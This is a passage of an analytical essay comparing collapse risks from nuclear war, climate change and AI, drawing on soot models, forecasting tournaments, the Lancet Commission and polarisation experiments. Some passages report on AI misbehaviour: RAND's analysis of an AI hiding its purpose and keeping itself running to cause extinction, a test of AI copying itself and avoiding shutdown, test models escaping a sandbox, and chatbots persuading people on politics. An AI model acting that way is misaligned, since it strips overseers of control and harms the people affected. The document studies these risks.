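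Some of these wars may also be larger than any that governments would fight. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads in total in 2025, fewer than the 500 in the fifth scenario. The US Congress requested a review of the subject, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee thinks countries would probably use about half of their warheads, and its largest baseline war has 2,000 explosions instead of 4,400.

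### The dispute over fires

The main challenge to these estimates came from *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, by a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The team took the smallest war, with 100 bombs, and simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the soot would go. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the earlier estimate of 5 million. But most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. Significant cooling lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

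Reisner's team also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up, as other researchers had done, and found similar cooling. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether burning cities would lift it that high.

Much depends on firestorms, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising hot air. The atomic bombing caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, probably because Nagasaki's ground is uneven. Critics including Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected that the Los Alamos simulation used a suburb of Atlanta as its target. By their calculation, the area that would burn held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, while a firestorm needs about 4. They also criticised the simulation for covering only 40 minutes and for using dry air.

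The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* with new simulations that used a range of fuel loads. They accepted that their simulated fires had not become a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Collapsed concrete can bury fuel and starve a fire of oxygen. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early, but agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

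Moisture now looks important because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, which lifts the smoke further. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that a firestorm can carry soot into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, if relative humidity is around 50% or more, which is common in much of the world. This weakens the Los Alamos result for any city where a firestorm forms, but it does not show that one would form in a city built of concrete.

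Other climate models also show cooling when soot rises high enough, but they differ on how long it lasts. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) estimates that the main effect on sunlight lasts about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a British model simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year and Russia by about 5 °C, and the effects last roughly six years.

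Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian model to simulate wars that produce 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. They found long-term cooling, but after a war in January the surface briefly warmed in the first summer, most clearly with the least soot. Doubling the soot also put more than 2.5 times as much into the highest layer, where it lasts longest. Scaling down the effects of a large war is therefore an unsafe way to estimate those of a small one.

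The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the two groups. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well, but know much less about how governments would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Each step adds uncertainty, so the committee thought nobody could yet predict precise outcomes for any particular war. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through several models and compare the results. The review did not cover radioactive fallout.

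Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have a reason to play down the danger, because the case for being able to launch a first strike is weaker if even a successful one would starve the attacker's own population. Ross also accepts that the scientists who first studied nuclear winter wanted to warn the public about nuclear war. These possible biases are good reasons to want independent studies, such as the one a United Nations panel expects to publish in 2027, but they are not evidence about how a concrete city would burn.

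The dispute matters most for small wars. A hundred bombs might cause slight cooling or a worldwide food crisis, depending on the fires. Even if the soot estimate for a war with 4,400 warheads were 30 times too high, the war would still produce 5 million tonnes of soot and kill 360 million people directly. The attacks would also wreck several of the world's largest economies at once. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions. A large nuclear war could therefore cause collapse without a nuclear winter, though a nuclear winter would make recovery much harder.

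Brian Toon, another of Xia's co-authors, is also cautious about the totals. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by Toon, says that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, but it describes the deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict. Other comparisons of threats also count famine in a nuclear war's toll. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal The Lancet did so when it estimated health losses.

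### Climate change as a cause of collapse

Greenhouse gases change the climate much more slowly than soot would. People have warmed the planet by about 1.3 °C since pre-industrial times, while the largest war in Xia's study would cool farmland by more than ten times as much within two years. Farmers and cities have more time to adapt to warming, but it lasts far longer than a nuclear winter.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases of climate change, including worldwide collapse and extinction, though they did not claim that either was likely. They worried about famine, extreme weather, disease and conflict, and about how these might combine. In a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, which very few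 people experience today. These places would include parts of two nuclear-armed states. Climate change is a risk factor because much of the damage could come from a war it made more likely.

How hot the world becomes depends on emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them. A standard approximation for carbon dioxide is

eventual warming = S × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

Here 280 is the pre-industrial concentration in parts per million, and S is the warming from each doubling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, considers an S of 2.5–4 °C likely. A concentration of 560 would therefore bring 2.5–4 °C of warming. At 1,300, about three times today's level, the formula gives 5.5–8.9 °C. In one model, low clouds over the ocean also break up at about that concentration, which adds another 8 °C. Its developers stress that this is very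 uncertain. Reaching 1,300 would take very high emissions for a long time.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* that climate researchers already rely heavily on extreme emissions scenarios, which have become implausible. They warned against both overstating and understating catastrophic risks. Kemp's group answered that these risks were still plausible and neglected. Both sides are partly right, because many studies examine the physical effects of very high emissions, but few ask whether those effects would bring down governments or stop trade. Moderate emissions could also cause more warming than expected if climate sensitivity (S) turned out to be high.

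Recent climate assessments predict severe harm with much more confidence than collapse. The IPCC expects greater warming to bring worse droughts, floods, heatwaves and famines, with many deaths. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress, or about 5 million in total, which is less than 0.1% of the world's population. nuclear-news' *Cryosphere faces permanent damage when world overshoots 1.5C, scientists warn* (2026) summarises a UN report that calls for warming to return to below 1 °C, ideally by 2150, because some losses of ice and snow would otherwise be permanent. Even permanent damage need not cause collapse, since people can move away from a coast or change their water supply while their governments survive.

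Other environmental damage raises the same difficulty. In *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), Partha Dasgupta described how deeply economies depend on nature, so continuing to degrade it would cause substantial harm. But Kareiva and Carranza (2018) argued that civilisation would probably survive the loss of species unless the loss was extreme, such as 90% of biodiversity. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill likewise consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low.

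These judgements are less reassuring about collapse, which requires much less damage than extinction. Xia and colleagues could model how soot would reduce the supply of calories, but nobody has a comparable model linking a given temperature to the failure of governments around the world. So although we have good evidence that climate change will cause great harm, we have little evidence either way about whether it could bring down civilisation.

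### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published an analysis of extinction risk from AI in 2025. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the method. A team of three started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

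The team examined three routes:

- **Nuclear weapons:** Even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.
- **Disease:** The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
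- **Climate:** Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. An AI could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable with much more powerful greenhouse gases, but it would need to direct industrial production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that it would be immensely hard for an AI to cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out. The AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after humans were gone. Each requirement also suggests a defence, such as closer monitoring of dangerous industries.

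The analysis offers much less reassurance about collapse than about extinction. Vermeer writes that the team was not interested in global catastrophe or societal collapse. In their study, a disease that left 800,000 survivors would not count as extinction, although it would destroy civilisation as we know it. A nuclear war could also cause collapse. If an AI set off the 4,400 warheads in the largest war Xia modelled, the soot and famine would be the same as if generals had done it. AI would change how likely the war was, and perhaps the survivors' chances afterwards.

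The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND's scenarios are too limited. An AI that had already taken control could turn people against one another or have new weapons built, and it would have unlimited time to finish. This follows from the argument about agency, that an AI could keep adapting to whatever survivors did. The objection is fair against any claim that RAND covered every route to extinction, because a team of three people cannot list everything that a more capable system might think of.

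A defender of RAND's method could reply that nobody can test a scenario with no limits. If the AI may have any technology, unlimited time and complete control over people, extinction follows from the assumptions, whatever the evidence about disease or industry. Other researchers can at least check the physical limits in RAND's narrower scenarios. The objection also assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step that most needs explaining. RAND's results are therefore most useful for testing particular routes to extinction. They show that some are harder than people tend to assume, but they cannot rule out other routes.

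### Damage is not probability

| Threat | Mechanism | Modelled deaths | Is recovery plausible? | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Soot blocks sunlight and crops fail | 255 million to 5.3 billion from famine | Yes, if enough people survive the first decade | Fires lift most of the soot above the rain |
| Climate change | Heat, drought and failed harvests, perhaps followed by conflict | About 5 million from four causes, 2030–2050; no estimate for a collapse | Probably, though some damage would be permanent | Governments and trade keep working under the strain |
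| AI | An AI takes control of weapons, disease or industry | No estimate; RAND asked only whether anyone would survive | Less likely if the AI is still active | An AI could gain that control unnoticed |

The death estimates in this table describe the damage if an event occurs, not how likely it is, so they can't be compared as risks. Xia and colleagues chose their six wars as illustrations and gave none of them a probability, so even an average of their death estimates would be meaningless. Physical models help to estimate the chance that an event would lead to collapse, which is missing from the historical record of nuclear weapons. The chance of the event itself matters just as much. Suppose that one disaster has a 2% chance of happening this century and a 90% chance of causing a collapse if it does, while another has a 30% chance of happening but only a 5% chance of causing a collapse.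 The risk of collapse is 1.8% from the first and 1.5% from the second, although the first is far more destructive. An AI system that gave false warnings of attack would not make existing warheads more powerful, but if it doubled the chance of nuclear war, it would double the risk of collapse from nuclear war.

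## Forecasts and surveys that compare the threats

Most published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war or an AI takeover come from asking people, usually specialists in the danger or superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions). In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both groups estimated both dangers using the same thresholds and dates, so it is the most useful of these exercises for comparing AI with war.

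### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The institute then mixed the teams so that each side could try to persuade the other. Finally, participants read other teams' arguments and gave their last forecasts.

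Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the person who made it. The Forecasting Research Institute could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but it needed a substitute for the long-range ones. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Someone who thought the experts' median would be 3% earned more if it turned out to be close to 3%. This gives people a reason to read each other's arguments carefully, but it rewards them for predicting the group's opinion, which may be wrong. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities for every danger, which is only weak evidence that the dangers are small.

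The Forecasting Research Institute defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people today. It counted an outcome as extinction if everyone died or if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The tournament's full report gives these medians for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
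|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe | Any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction | AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction | Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction | Any cause | 1% | 6% |

In the experts' column, AI specialists answered the AI questions and 13 nuclear specialists answered the nuclear ones, so the column does not show how one group ranked the two dangers. Almost all the superforecasters answered both sets of questions, so their column does show such a ranking.

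### Why the order reverses

The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. These answers are consistent if an AI catastrophe, once it happened, would be much more likely to kill everyone. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how much more likely:

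- AI: 0.38 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 18%, or about one catastrophe in six
- Nuclear weapons: 0.074 ÷ 4 ≈ 2%, or about one in 54

The participants' written arguments help explain the low nuclear figure. They argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would aim a warhead at the remote islands or Arctic areas where some people live, whereas an AI trying to kill everyone could search for survivors.

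Collapse falls between the two thresholds. Subtracting the probability of extinction from that of catastrophe leaves about 3.9% for nuclear weapons and 1.75% for AI in the superforecasters' answers, a ratio of more than two to one. The specialists' answers leave 9% for AI and about 7.5% for nuclear weapons, which puts AI ahead by a much smaller ratio. These differences are approximate because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. They may also include disasters that fall short of collapse, since one that killed a tenth of humanity might leave most governments intact.

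The nuclear question also covers more than human conflict. It includes any deadly incident involving nuclear weapons, so a war that began with a faulty AI warning would count as nuclear. The superforecasters' 4% therefore includes some disasters in which AI would also be a cause under the rule of joint causation. Several teams said they were unsure how advanced AI would affect nuclear risk.

The institute's choice of experts may have raised their estimates. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that gives a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project might be unusually open to alarming ideas. This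 is plausible but untested. The nuclear specialists and the 45 experts from other fields both gave a median of 8% for catastrophe, so the specialists were not simply promoting their own subject in that forecast. Their figure for extinction, however, was almost three times as high as the other experts'.

### How forecasters arrived at a nuclear estimate

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Most participants put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one team's finding that the choice of base rate could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

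Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three, which sets the chance of n clear years, (1 − p)^n, to 5%. Solving for the yearly chance p gives roughly

highest plausible yearly chance ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 77 years, the rule gives about 3.9% a year. A risk that high would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, so this figure is an upper limit rather than a best estimate. The superforecasters' 4% for the whole period is far below that limit, so it is consistent with the record, but the record is only weak evidence for it.

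Other participants counted close calls and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. The result depends almost entirely on those guesses. If there were 21 close calls and each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so is 19%. If each had a 5% chance, it is 66%. Some close calls may also still be secret.

The teams disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could starve a tenth of humanity, while others doubted that a worldwide nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter at all. This may be why the superforecasters' and nuclear specialists' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by more than seven for extinction. They seem to have disagreed more about the effects of the soot than about whether a war would start.

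### Why the two sides did not converge

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion. Their estimates differed most on AI. If both sides were rational and had heard the same arguments, one would expect their estimates to move closer together.

The format may explain some of this. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hurried notes and replies that took more than a week. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and had forgotten the reasoning behind it by the time any feedback came. Another thought video calls might have worked better than comment threads.

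The institute's later project on AI risk, which brought together 22 people, some sceptical and some concerned, suggests that the format was not the main problem. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants, who were all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

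One of the best questions was whether an independent testing group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were not persuaded by the theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such ability. However, the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

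No event before 2030 was therefore likely to settle most of their disagreement. The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely anything so drastic happens, and the concerned group to what a superintelligent system could do, so they could agree about the next few years of AI and still disagree about the century. OpenAI's test models have since escaped from their sandbox, during a hacking exercise in July 2026. That is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for, but still some way from a system that copies itself and resists being switched off.

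### The questions that have been settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

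| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have forecast AI progress better partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general, so their record on AI does not necessarily make them more likely to be right about AI catastrophe. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from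 the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well because many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not happen. They would do badly at predicting a collapse, because it would be a break with the past.

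The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one person's estimate, at least on short-term questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust by seeing who forecast best in the short term. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found almost no connection between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about AI, nuclear war or the other dangers. Superforecasters' records cover questions up to about two years ahead, so it was never certain that their skill would carry over to 2100. These first results give no sign that it does, though they cover under a quarter of the tournament's questions.

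### A larger panel on nuclear war

Only 13 nuclear specialists had answered the tournament's questions about catastrophe. In 2024 the institute surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the probability of a smaller disaster, a nuclear conflict that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Both groups thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause. The experts also estimated that six policies, including better crisis communication between nuclear powers, would together roughly halve the risk.

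The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance to a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 with a death toll about 80 times higher. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely over the same period. The later survey covered about 21 years instead of 28, but reducing 1.83% in proportion still gives 1.4%. The two panels were not identical, and the 2022 forecasts were made in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when nuclear war may have seemed more likely. Even so, the comparison suggests that a superforecaster's estimate of a very small risk could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The specialists did rate the smaller disaster as more likely, giving it a 5% chance by 2045, compared with 3.4% for the larger one by 2050.

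Some more recent figures sound far more alarming because they measure something else. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that nearly half of the strategists it surveyed expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This figure is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, not the probability of it. Their forecast would also be correct if someone fired a single weapon at a warship, which would not bring civilisation close to collapse.

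### The Lancet Commission's ranking

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet examined hundreds of possible dangers and chose 17 that governments could realistically do something about. Dockrill (2026) lists them in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. The commission wrote that two had "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious AI, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. The other 15 include pandemics, climate change, conventional war, smoking and income inequality. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century, and mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made one yet.

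The Commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it modelled a plausible best case and a plausible worst case for 2025 to 2100. The difference between them, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls "amenable" DALYs, is the loss that better policy might avoid. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives these totals:

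| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

COVID-19 caused the loss of about half a billion DALYs, so the figure for malicious AI equals about 20 such pandemics. The figures for AI and nuclear conflict are the damage each event would do, weighted by its probability. For example, the Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths. This is an average across possible outcomes. A 2.5% chance of a famine that killed 5.3 billion people would give about the same average, and so would a 14% chance of a war that killed 950 million.

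This is why obesity, which already harms a very large number of people every year, can rank above a nuclear war that will probably not happen. That comparison may help a health minister divide a budget, but it is a poor guide to what could bring down civilisation. Hospitals, farms and governments can keep working while people lose 23 billion healthy years over three-quarters of a century, but they might not survive if people lost half as many in a single year. The figure for climate change is low because it covers only direct effects that the Commission could measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution, and leaves out displacement, drought and any war that warming helps to cause.

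Malicious AI leads nuclear conflict by about 11%, a gap far too small to be meaningful because the AI figure depends on a probability that nobody knows even roughly. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the Commission put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3%, more than seven times as high, according to AI specialists.

Anderson also traces both numbers to the 2022 tournament, where the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The Commission uses the tournament's threshold for nuclear extinction as well, which is fewer than 5,000 survivors. It converted these risks into a measure of health but did not produce a new estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, so its agreement with the tournament is not independent confirmation, although newspaper readers could easily mistake it for that. The forecasts were four years old when the Commission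 published them, and by then AI had progressed faster than the forecasters expected.

The label "malicious AI" is also misleading. It suggests misuse, but *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage in which the Commission includes loss of control to "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The total of 10.4 billion DALYs therefore covers both attacks by people and takeovers by machines, and does not separate the two.

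Human conflict appears on the list twice. According to Cribb, the Commission's model projects 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100, in addition to its estimate for nuclear conflict. Combining the two kinds of war would move human conflict up the ranking, and splitting AI into misuse and loss of control would move AI down. However, the entries cannot simply be added because, as Dockrill notes, the Commission calculated each burden separately, so the totals overlap.

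### Ord, AI researchers and the public

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the best-known attempt by one person to compare these dangers. They cover existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, from 2020:

- **AI with goals that conflict with ours:** 1 in 10
- **Engineered pandemics:** 1 in 30
- **Nuclear war:** 1 in 1,000
- **Climate change:** 1 in 1,000
- **All causes together:** 1 in 6

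Ord means his estimates as rough guides to the size of each risk. They cover existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, which could account for part of the difference between his 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the wider category makes the nuclear figures harder to explain, because the nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe. Ord's ratio of a hundred to one between AI and nuclear war therefore depends on an unusually low estimate for nuclear war as well as a high one for AI.

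AI researchers tend to give answers between Ord's and the superforecasters'. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. The average was higher, about 14%, because a minority gave very large numbers. When the question mentioned an inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People who build AI know how it works but have no special record of forecasting its effects on society. The respondents also did not estimate the risk from nuclear war, so we cannot tell from the survey which danger they consider greater.

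Some individual experts give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10%. Anderson points out that this is over three times the probability the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Hubinger had seen four more years of AI progress than they had, but people who make such statements in public are not a random sample of experts.

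The public tends to give higher estimates than superforecasters. In a survey alongside the tournament, 478 American college graduates gave a median of 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for extinction from nuclear weapons, the latter 27 times the superforecasters' figure. But these answers are extremely sensitive to how the question is asked. When the institute let members of the public answer in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction fell by a factor of about a million, which would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

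Most people see percentages in election and weather forecasts, where figures below 1% are rare, and see odds of one in a million in lotteries. Readers of the tournament's announcement disagreed over whether the odds or the accompanying examples of rare events had lowered the estimates. Either way, the public's answers do not measure a belief people already held. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. Nobody has shown how much smaller, and even a hundredth of the effect would be larger than most of the differences between AI and nuclear war in these surveys.

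Opinion polls usually ask people how worried they are. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Such polls can show whether voters would support regulation, but they don't measure the size of the risk, since it is reasonable to worry about even a 1% chance of extinction.

### What untested forecasts can show

We can judge a weather forecaster by comparing hundreds of forecasts with the weather, but we can't test forecasts of extinction this way. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote before the tournament that such contests are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

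Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help. Suppose that we now consider the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% equally credible, and that AI has not wiped out humanity by the end of the century. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 99.62% and the specialists 97%. By Bayes' rule, our confidence in the superforecasters should rise to

0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

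Seventy-eight years of survival would move us by less than one percentage point.

The narrow margins of error in the tournament's report do not solve this problem, because they measure how precisely the institute found the middle of the group's estimates. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from any cause, the upper limit is only about twice the lower one. But if a thousand people all made the same mistake, the margin would also be very narrow, and the estimate would still be wrong.

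The forecasts are more useful for comparing dangers than for measuring them. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic than others or use small percentages differently. Either tendency would affect all of a person's answers, so it partly cancels out when we compare the same person's estimates for AI and nuclear war. The reversal among the superforecasters is therefore better evidence than either of the percentages behind it. But it is evidence only of what well-informed people believed in 2022, and nearly all of them could have made the same mistake about AI.

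Forecasts also help identify what people disagree about. The tournament showed that disagreement about nuclear extinction is largely disagreement about nuclear winter, which scientists can study with better models of burning cities. For AI, the next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can) exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

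## Experiments on whether AI deepens or reduces political division

Researchers can test one way in which AI might make conflict more likely, though they cannot run experiments on the distant future. Software now ranks much of the news that people see, and chatbots can argue with them about politics. If these systems make opposing groups more hostile, they deepen a division that is already a warning sign of civil war where institutions are weak. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign a treatment by chance, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment rather than to the kind of people who would have chosen it.

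### Feeds ranked by algorithms

Social media companies use algorithms to choose which posts each user sees first. Critics fear that an algorithm designed to get reactions will promote hostile posts, because people react to them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how such posts affect users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025.

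The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For a week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

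Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Either true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues equate the estimates with three years or more of change in American partisan feeling. This comparison makes the effects sound large mainly because the average changes slowly, by about 0.7 degrees a year. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

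In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for about three months. One experiment replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, and another showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. These results are compatible with the one from X, because neither change specifically targeted hostile posts. A chronological feed can still be full of them, and like-minded sources may post mostly about things other than politics.

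*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the null result. In 2023, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had already led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds afterwards. The Meta experiments may likewise have come too late to undo the effects of years of use.

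X's algorithm moved opinions in one direction, but turning it on or off did not significantly change how people felt about the other party. Of all these experiments, only the one that directly targeted hostile posts changed hostility, by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

A chatbot can answer a person's own objections, which a post in a feed cannot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest test of this. The study used 19 language models to try to change people's minds on 707 political issues, and nearly 77,000 British adults took part. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the side the model argued for. A month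 after one of the experiments, 36–42% of the effect remained.

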